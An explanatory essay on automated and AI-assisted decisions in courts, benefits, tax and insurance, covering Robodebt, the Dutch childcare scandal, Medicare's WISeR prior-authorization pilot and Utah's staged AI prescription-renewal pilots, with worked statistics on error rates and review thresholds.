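Unlike a risk score, a language model can read briefs and write a judgment. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to about thirty US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and some included a precedent in his favor. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the precedent, though their written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy.

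In a second experiment, published in early 2026, the same researchers asked GPT-5 which state's law applied to a car accident. The model gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges had done so 52% of the time.

These results cast doubt on the view that human judges reliably apply the law, and on the idea that written reasons reveal how a judge decided. A model's reasons may not reveal how it decided either. The results don't show that the model would be the better judge. Briggs says judges dispense equity and mercy as well as law, and some of what the experiments count as error may be an attempt at these. It may also be favoritism, and a litigant who got less sympathy would have good reason to prefer the model.

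Both cases also consisted of tidy written briefs on a narrow legal question, with no witnesses, and the judges had little time and nothing at stake. Imai's team tested a language model on the Dane County bail cases, which required predicting a person's behavior, and it did worse than the judge. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to establish the facts when witnesses disagree.

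### Consent, appeal and the shortage of judges

European human rights law doesn't explicitly grant the right to a human judge that people often claim. It guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos calls it a massively difficult question whether a machine could be one. A weaker version of the right would let a machine decide first, as long as anyone could bring the case to a human before the decision became final.

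Consent is the simplest way to respect this, but consent can easily mean little. Vos himself predicts that people will soon automatically agree to machine decisions. A company could put the agreement in the small print of a phone contract. A defendant in jail might accept an AI's ruling today because no judge is free until next month. For consent to be informed, people should give it after the dispute has begun, with an honest estimate of the wait for a judge and no penalty for choosing one.

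Appeals work better in civil courts than in clinics, because every wrong judgment between two parties has a loser who knows about it. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 small claims and gets 8% wrong. Suppose also that half the people who wrongly lost ask a judge to rehear their case, and so do a quarter of those who rightly lost. In the cases they rehear, judges correct 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly reverse 5% of its correct decisions.

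| Arrangement | Cases a judge hears | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 800 |
| Judge reviews every case | 10,000 | 620 |
| Judge rehears a case if the loser asks | 2,700 | 595 |

Rehearing on request does slightly better than reviewing everything, and takes about a quarter of the work, because people who wrongly lost are more likely to ask. If they asked no more often than the others, 755 wrong decisions would remain. That could easily happen if there were a fee, or if the losers were tenants who couldn't understand the letter while the landlords had lawyers. The judge must also hear the case afresh. In many appeals, the court only checks whether the first decision contained a legal error, which would leave the AI's findings of fact standing. An appeal also comes too late for someone who has already spent a month in jail or lost contact with a child.

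Delay and expensive lawyers keep people out of court, much as a shortage of doctors keeps patients from treatment. Briggs reported in 2016 that ordinary people in England and Wales had very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims, because of the cost of lawyers and the risk of having to pay for the other side's. AI can now draft a passable claim for free, and Briggs expects a "tsunami" of such claims. Vos estimates that 15 million people there have a civil dispute each year. If AI led 1% of them to sue when they otherwise wouldn't have, the courts would have 150,000 more cases a year. The courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but the pandemic wiped it out.

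The shortage of lawyers is therefore a reason to let AI advise people, as it already does, but not in itself a reason to let it judge them. The shortage of judges is a better reason, but a weaker one than a shortage of doctors is for letting AI treat patients. A patient who accepts an AI's treatment because she has no doctor takes the risk herself in the hope of getting better. When a claimant gets a quick ruling from an AI, much of the risk of error falls on the person she is suing, who may have been happy to wait. Gorer also fears a two-tier system in which only large disputes get human attention. In a dispute over a kettle, both sides may prefer an AI ruling to no decision at all, and a court service could find out by offering them one with a free rehearing.

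## Benefits, tax and insurance coverage decisions

When a benefits office wrongly approves a claim, taxpayers share the cost and hardly notice it, but a wrong refusal can leave one family unable to pay the rent. The claimant may also find it hard to object, because the agency holds the file and can stop her payments, while she may have only a letter she doesn't understand. These are reasons to let an AI approve people who meet clear rules, and to have a human make any decision that refuses a claim, demands money back or accuses someone of fraud.

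A wrong approval can harm the claimant. If the agency later asks for the money back, she may have already spent it and be left in debt. An agency that automates approvals could prevent this by writing off overpayments that the claimant had no reason to notice. In health insurance, a wrong approval can also cause physical harm, because a patient may have an operation she didn't need.

### Approvals by machine, refusals by humans

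Suppose 100,000 people apply for a payment of $1,000, and 80,000 of them are entitled to it. Software approves 70,000 immediately, 700 of them wrongly, and passes the other 30,000 to staff. If a claim takes 20 minutes to check, the staff work 10,000 hours instead of about 33,000. At $40 an hour, the agency saves roughly $930,000 in staff time and pays out $700,000 by mistake. The staff would have made some of those wrong payments too, so automation adds less than $700,000 in wrong payments. But that amount could rise once dishonest applicants learn which answers get approved, so the agency would still need people to check a random sample of approvals.

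The 30,000 claims that go to staff include 10,700 valid ones. Many probably come from people whose circumstances the form doesn't cover, such as a cleaner with four employers or a widow with a foreign marriage certificate. If the agency uses its savings to cut staff, these people will wait longer than before. For someone with no other income, a refusal after three months may also be worse than a quick one, because she can't appeal until she is refused.

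The staff know that the software did not approve the claims they review, and they may treat that as evidence against the claimant. Experiments have had mixed results on how readily officials defer to software, but a heavy caseload can make review meaningless either way. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had signed 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had compared each test with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, but patients could still be left with the bill.

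Automation works well in the Nordic countries when the law is clear and the state already has the facts. Norway and Sweden pay child benefit to most new parents without an application, because the population register records the birth. Sweden's tax agency fills in most of a person's tax return from figures that employers and banks report. In 2020 Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and driving permits. It found that automation had made the work cheaper and more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to find cases with a high risk of error. These systems mostly apply fixed rules and don't need AI.

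Sweden has also had a failure with a system that could take benefits away. Its employment service used software to decide whether unemployed people had broken the conditions for their payments, but stopped in 2018. AlgorithmWatch, a research group, reported that 10–15% of the decisions were probably wrong.

### Robodebt: a wrong rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation to reclaim benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that claimants had reported with the yearly totals that employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match, it asked the claimant to explain. If the claimant didn't respond or left gaps, the system filled in the missing earnings with a fortnightly average of the tax office figure, according to the acting ombudsman's official report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*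 (Glenn, 2017).

The law instead counted income in the fortnight in which a person had "first earned, derived or received" it, as the Federal Court of Australia (2025) states in a later case. A yearly total doesn't show which fortnight that was.

An invented example shows how averaging creates a debt. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

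| Each fortnight on benefit | True earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income counted | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $75 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the student appears to owe $5,525, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the bill to about $6,078. Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same rule, a claimant who earns $300 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $75 of benefit each fortnight she works, but her average of $150 wouldn't reduce her benefit at all. Glenn found that averaging had helped some people and overstated the debts of others.

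Many claimants resembled the student in the example. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* says that few people on benefits have stable earnings all year, and that students are especially likely to be misjudged because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Peter Whiteford, the social policy professor who wrote the article, had warned about averaging in 2017. He thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

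The error came from dividing a total by the number of fortnights, and no AI was involved. Glenn reports that from July 2015, a year before the automated system began, staff used the same approach by hand on 100,000 cases. Staff could not have protected claimants by following their instructions carefully, because the instructions contained the mistake.

Automation made the harm much larger. Under the older process, the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and had people investigate the 20,000 that looked most serious. With automation, it planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. It also stopped using its legal powers to get wage records from employers, and left claimants to find payslips that could be several years old. The first letters didn't give the compliance team's phone number. The official inquiry said that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key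 factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Both findings can be true, because a caseworker who phoned the employer would have discovered that the student had no debt, but one who only checked the division would have confirmed the debt.

Oversight failed too. Glenn criticized the letters and the online system, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Glenn had checked whether the program followed its rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also asked whether the rules were lawful, and found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. By then a Federal Court judge had put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme had come under heavy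 public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019.

Even correct payslips don't always settle the calculation. In *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*, Anderson describes a separate problem with how the benefits agency had divided income between fortnights. The agency paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it took legal advice, and another 87,000 files were in question. *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a claimant whose weekly payslips didn't line up with the fortnights used for his benefit. In December 2020 Australia changed the law so that earnings count when the employer pays them, a date that a computer can read from payroll data. An agency may need to ask parliament to simplify a rule before automating it.

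### When a fraud score picks out the innocent

Even when AI applies a lawful rule, it can cause harm if officials treat a fraud flag as proof. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants (1%) commit fraud. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 900 of them, along with 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claimants. About 85% of the 5,850 people flagged would be innocent.

The tool is still useful for choosing whom to check. If officials checked 5,850 people at random, they would expect to find about 58 frauds, compared with 900 among the 5,850 people the tool flags. But stopping payments to everyone flagged would punish more than five innocent people for each guilty one. The tool would need a specificity of about 99.1% for even half of those flagged to be guilty. The agency could instead ask each person flagged for a missing document, which would be little trouble for honest people, and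 have an investigator judge the reply on evidence other than the score.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare, and the parents paid the rest. For years it held that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share was entitled to nothing, so even a small shortfall meant repaying the whole advance. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers 90% of it, and the mother can prove she paid €1,000 of her €1,200 share. A proportionate rule would reduce her benefit by €180, but the authority's rule required her to return all €10,800.

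The parliamentary inquiry's 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that this treatment had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the administration. The country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned in January 2021.

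AI contributed to the harm, but it didn't set the penalty. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to officials. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. It also describes how officials weren't told why a score was high, so they didn't know what problem to look for. The country's data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data. In other cases, investigators who suspected a childcare agency stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it, without relying on a model.

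Humans were therefore involved throughout the Dutch scandal, and policy caused most of the harm. The model made it worse by selecting, in a discriminatory way, whom officials would examine. Requiring a human to approve every refusal would have changed little, because officials were applying the same harsh policy to people the model had already marked as suspicious. Limiting how much officials could reclaim for a small error would have helped far more.

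### Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, is now testing the approval-refusal rule. Under traditional Medicare, doctors rarely had to get permission before treating a patient. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required advance approval for some treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 41 types of service considered vulnerable to fraud and waste, most commonly steroid injections for back pain, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). A doctor can still treat a patient without advance approval, but a company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

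One private company in each state uses AI to help review the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible but says that technology alone cannot refuse a request (*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*). A licensed clinician has to review each refusal. Some private insurers had told CMS that they approved services with very clear criteria almost instantly (*Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services*, 2025). Little is public about what the companies' AI systems do or how often their clinicians disagree with them.

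A patient's treatment can be delayed even though no clinician has considered whether she needs it. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lets a company dismiss a request with missing or invalid details, such as a wrong billing number, without reviewing whether the treatment is necessary. The doctor then has to start again. If the company refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. But a formal appeal is available only if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare refuses to pay. A patient who can't risk having to pay may therefore never get an appeal.

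The companies earn money from refusals and nothing from approvals. For each refusal, Medicare takes the average cost of the service in the area, subtracts a discount for savings it was already making, and pays the company 25% of what remains. For a $2,000 treatment with a 10% discount, that is $450. A company with the worst quality score still gets 90% of this, or $405. By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains.

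CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against wrongful refusals. A company loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, gets paid only once per patient and service, and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the program. These rules should deter companies from wrongly refusing requests from doctors who persist, but they are much less effective when doctors give up. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests for the $2,000 treatment and doctors get 60 of the refusals reversed. The company earns $16,200 from the other 40, even with the worst quality score.

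The pilot also exempts doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved. This saves good doctors a lot of paperwork, but the company that makes the decisions also determines who qualifies. If it wrongly refuses three of a doctor's twenty valid requests, she falls to 85% and has to keep submitting requests. The company can then earn more by refusing her later requests. Medicare could remove this conflict by paying the company a fixed fee for each review and a bonus for decisions that independent auditors find correct, whether approvals or refusals.

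The pilot had problems in its first months. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of government records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit. The records show that one request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to respond within three days, and that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. EFF sees these figures as support for reports of unusually high refusal rates. The figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, and the pilot deliberately targets treatments that doctors may overuse.

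Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS shortly before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Approving too much was the safer error, because it cost Medicare money but did not keep patients from treatment. Even so, doctors in Ohio complained of waiting weeks for answers while patients were in pain.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, the Arizona company hadn't sent any decision letters, and Virtix's refusals showed patterns that CMS questioned. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks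 to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The survey comes from a hospital association and a senator who opposes the pilot, so it is not neutral, but the CMS letters support the complaints about delay.

The best evidence on treatment compares the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than researchers expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general fall in treatment is an unlikely explanation. Levin-Scherz also notes that the data include people who aren't on Medicare. If the pilot didn't affect them, the fall among Medicare patients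 must have been larger.

Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of having to ask permission, because some doctors may have stopped offering injections to avoid the paperwork. CMS could measure the AI's effect by randomly assigning requests to clinicians who use it and clinicians who don't, and following the patients who went untreated.

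The pilot may not last long enough for that. GAO, Congress's auditing office, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress passed a temporary spending law without the ban. That law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to block the pilot's funding.

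Several states have passed their own laws on refusals by private insurers. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make decisions about medical necessity. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal based on medical necessity individually, and Texas bars insurers' reviewers from letting an automated system make a refusal, even in part. None of these laws governs traditional Medicare, and they generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly. A law that requires only a doctor's decision would do little about reviews like Cigna's unless the regulator also checked how long doctors spend on each file.

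### Legal limits on fully automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions whether or not they use AI. Article 22 bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need such a law, because a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse consent.

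The word "solely" could have left a large loophole, because an agency might add a human who always agreed with the machine. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost everyone whose score was too low.

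The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score if officials nearly always stop the payments of people it flags. The court didn't say how much reliance is too much, so an agency should record how often its officials depart from the score. If they almost never do, it would be risky to tell a court that humans make the decisions.

Robodebt shows why a law limited to AI would be too narrow. The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act will also cover AI that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the rule probably wouldn't cover a program that averaged income as Robodebt did, although Article 22 of the GDPR still would.

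The UK, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions if the organization tells the person affected and lets them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health information. A British agency could therefore automate a decision based on someone's savings more easily than one about their disability. The Act also treats a decision as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so having an official sign it without reviewing it shouldn't make it a human decision.

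Germany's general law on administrative procedure lets an authority fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. An authority could therefore automatically refuse a pension to someone plainly below the pension age, but it would need an official to approve a claim that depends on weighing the claimant's circumstances. For refusals that a claimant can easily check, this test works better than the approval-refusal rule. It would not have stopped Robodebt, whose designers thought they were applying a clear rule.

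Finland combines the two approaches. Since 2023, its authorities have been able to automate decisions that don't need case-by-case judgment, but they must let people request a free review unless the decision gave them what they asked for.

Germany has separate provisions for tax and social benefits, which allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. The tax return includes a field where people can explain facts that don't fit the form, and an entry there sends the return to a human. A taxpayer with unusual circumstances can therefore get a human to look at her case before the decision, instead of having to appeal afterwards. The tax office must also pick some returns at random for officials to check.

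## Removing human review in stages: Utah's prescription pilots

Germany and Finland passed permanent laws about which decisions a computer may make alone, while Utah is trying to collect evidence first. It suspends particular rules for one company at a time, has doctors approve every AI prescription at the start, and plans to reduce that review if the results are good. Seven months into the first pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although headlines often say that Utah already lets an AI prescribe without a doctor.

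### What Utah waives

A 2024 state law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allows it to run the sandbox. The office can set a rule aside only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions. The office can end an agreement at any time.

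The first agreement is with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all the parties signed in October 2025. The division promises not to act against Doctronic for practicing without a license when its AI renews a prescription for a drug on an agreed list. It makes a similar promise to any doctor who relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient, and takes part in the renewal only as the named prescriber.

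The waiver covers only enforcement by that division. An injured patient can still sue, and federal law still applies, as do the rules on privacy, data security and disclosure. But the agreement relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

The office assures the public that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the state's promise not to discipline the named physician over the renewal. A patient could still sue her, but without the threat of discipline, she has one less reason to read the prescriptions issued under her name.

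### One renewal from request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in Utah has run out of losartan, a blood-pressure drug on Doctronic's list of about 190. The renewal costs her $4, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers. It then searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for anything more recent. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a physician.

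Next the AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests she was due for. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the first stage, a Utah-licensed physician approves the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that an AI wrote the renewal and can send it back to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the woman has to see a clinician in person or by video.

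The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. It must refer a case to a physician if the facts conflict, the case is too complex or the drug may be causing a problem. The patient can also ask for a human at any point. These safeguards depend heavily on what the patient knows. If her kidneys have begun to fail but nobody has tested them, she can answer every question honestly and still get the tablets.

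A second company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, mainly for depression and anxiety. Its agreement excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The AI must stop and refer the patient if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Patients who want to keep their medicine have some reason to hide the first three.

### How the stages work

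The table compares three pilots. The third belongs to Nolla Health, which Utah approved in October 2026 to write first prescriptions for acne.

| Pilot | Doctors approve each case first | Doctors review each case afterwards | Doctors check a sample | Agreement with doctors required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
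| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Hundreds of cases, with two doctors each | Weekly reviews | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

From the second stage on, doctors can catch a bad renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy. The signed agreement for the Doctronic pilot requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals in this middle stage, but press accounts often leave the stage out or describe it as a 10% sample.

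Legion's thresholds, set by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. The first threshold is imprecise because the sample is small. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about one time in eight, and one with a rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine. The next 1,000 cases provide a better test, but the renewals have already gone out by then.

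Doctronic's original 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug on the list, so the change to 250 prescriptions per group is a clear improvement. How much it helps depends on how the state draws the groups. The agreement's drug list puts the allergy tablet cetirizine in the same class as prednisone, a steroid that can cause serious harm in long-term use. If the groups follow those classes, 250 renewals, mostly for allergy tablets, could end advance approval for prednisone too.

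### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases, and in the other 9% wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed that 9% and usually thought the renewal could go ahead without the extra information, so at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites only the 97% figure and calls the review "very reasonable".

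The first doctor would have approved 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The 97% figure counts renewals that at least one of the two doctors would have approved. It could not be lower than 91%, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had queried. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor queried nine, and the second queried three of those nine. If the second doctor had reviewed all 100 and been just as cautious as the first, he would have queried another six, and both doctors would have approved only 85.

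Utah plans to remove approval by a single doctor, so 91% is the more relevant figure. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Legion needs. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% threshold only on the second measure, so an agreement should define the measure as well as the number.

The doctors may have been too cautious in some of the 9% of renewals they queried. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If that is right, no AI could agree with them much more often. The published percentages don't confirm it, because the second doctor saw only disputed cases. The office could check by having two doctors independently review the same random sample. It could also mix in renewals that ordinary clinics had approved. If the doctors queried 9% of those too, the AI would be no worse than current practice.

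Doctors judged 69% of the AI's referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious. Goodman and Morgan doubt that the AI can identify which patients to refer. Combining the referral figures with the approvals gives a rough estimate of its sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral whom it referred. Among 100 requests, the AI correctly referred about 19 patients. By the first doctor's standard, it failed to refer another six or seven who needed more information, so its sensitivity was about 75%. If a case counts only when both doctors queried it, the AI missed about two and its sensitivity was about 90%, still below the 97% figure.

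All these ratings came from Doctronic's own physicians, who had a reason to want the pilot to succeed. They also relied on information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate, so if the AI failed to ask about a new drug, the file would look complete and the doctor would probably agree. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state has started an independent review.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, though the state says it isn't rushing to make it less cautious. If Doctronic changes the setting, the count of 250 should restart, as it should after a change of model.

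### What a clean record can establish

Even if 250 renewals cause no serious harm, the risk may not be low. Suppose each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm. The chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* renewals is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/*n*.

| Renewals without serious harm | 95% upper bound on the risk | Harmed per million renewals at that risk |
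|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true risk may be far below these limits, or even zero. But to rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000, a regulator needs about 30,000 cases with no serious harm, or about 47,000 if one occurs. After the first 1,250 patients, Doctronic's doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and doctors checked 100 of them, it would take 25 years to reach 30,000 reviewed cases.

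The number of cases should therefore depend on the drug. If the worst likely outcome of a wrong renewal is an itchy nose, 250 cases may be plenty. A wrong renewal of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, so a doctor could keep approving those renewals long after the AI has started renewing allergy tablets on its own.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm. Doctors who review a renewal see the conversation and the drug record but not what happens when the patient takes the tablets. Doctronic must report any bad outcome of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who faints at home may never tell the company. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of a serious incident. Phoning patients a few weeks after a renewal,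 as researchers did after visits in the Kenyan trial, would make such a record much more convincing.

A doctor had also approved each of those renewals, so the clean record reflects the work of both the AI and the doctor. The renewals that doctors stopped are better evidence about the AI alone. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it analyzed as none, minor, or minor to moderate.

Comparing the AI with ordinary care would take even more patients. If one ordinary renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

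None of this shows whether patients benefit. The AI and a doctor can agree to renew a drug that no longer helps. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that failing to take prescribed medicine leads to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But patients miss doses for many reasons, and the estimate doesn't show how many deaths quicker renewals would prevent. At three months the office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. The office could offer the service to a random half of eligible patients, then compare how many days each group goes without medicine and how well each group's blood pressure is controlled.

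A quick renewal can also be bad for a patient. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, the Stanford health-law scholar, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up. A patient who renews online for $4 may miss the check-up that would have found her diabetes.

### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The signatories said they had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. They wrote that patients who skip this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for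 months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They added that the board had an advisory role and should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. Physician approval is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later stages. Officials have since set up a working group with the board.

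Others objected to how the state would decide that the AI was ready. The ACP wrote to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become intermittent. Mello considered the pre-launch evidence thin. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, conducted by the company's founders and others. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those patients had new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about when to stop a drug someone has taken for years.

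### Missing health records

The most practical objection is that Doctronic's AI sees which drugs a patient has collected but usually not her medical record. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that this matters most in long-term illness, which is exactly what the pilot covers. It considered three options:

- Doctronic could renew a drug only if it obtained the patient's record or she accepted a free video visit.
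- Doctronic would have to recommend one of these, but could still renew if the patient refused both and gave a reason.
- Nothing would change.

The office chose the second option. It argued that the first, stricter rule would restrict access, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But those people could have qualified by accepting the free visit, so the stricter rule would have excluded only patients who refused the visit and whose records Doctronic couldn't get. The office also wants to learn from patients' reasons for refusing, but it could collect those under the stricter rule too.

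Its other argument, that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is doubtful. The memorandum itself proposes requiring recent laboratory results for four drugs on the list: the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent clots. The list also includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum identifies kidney function as relevant. If those results matter, a patient's refusal to share her record is a poor reason to go ahead without them.

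The office accepted some of the criticism. It proposed screening questions about bleeding for the anti-clotting drugs and regular physician visits for patients who take them. It also told Doctronic to delete a term of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

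### Federal law and the FDA

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which also reserve prescribing for licensed practitioners. The state argues that every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name and federal identification number. That argument is convincing while the physician reads each prescription, but it is much less clear that the name would satisfy federal rules if the AI sent a renewal the physician had never seen.

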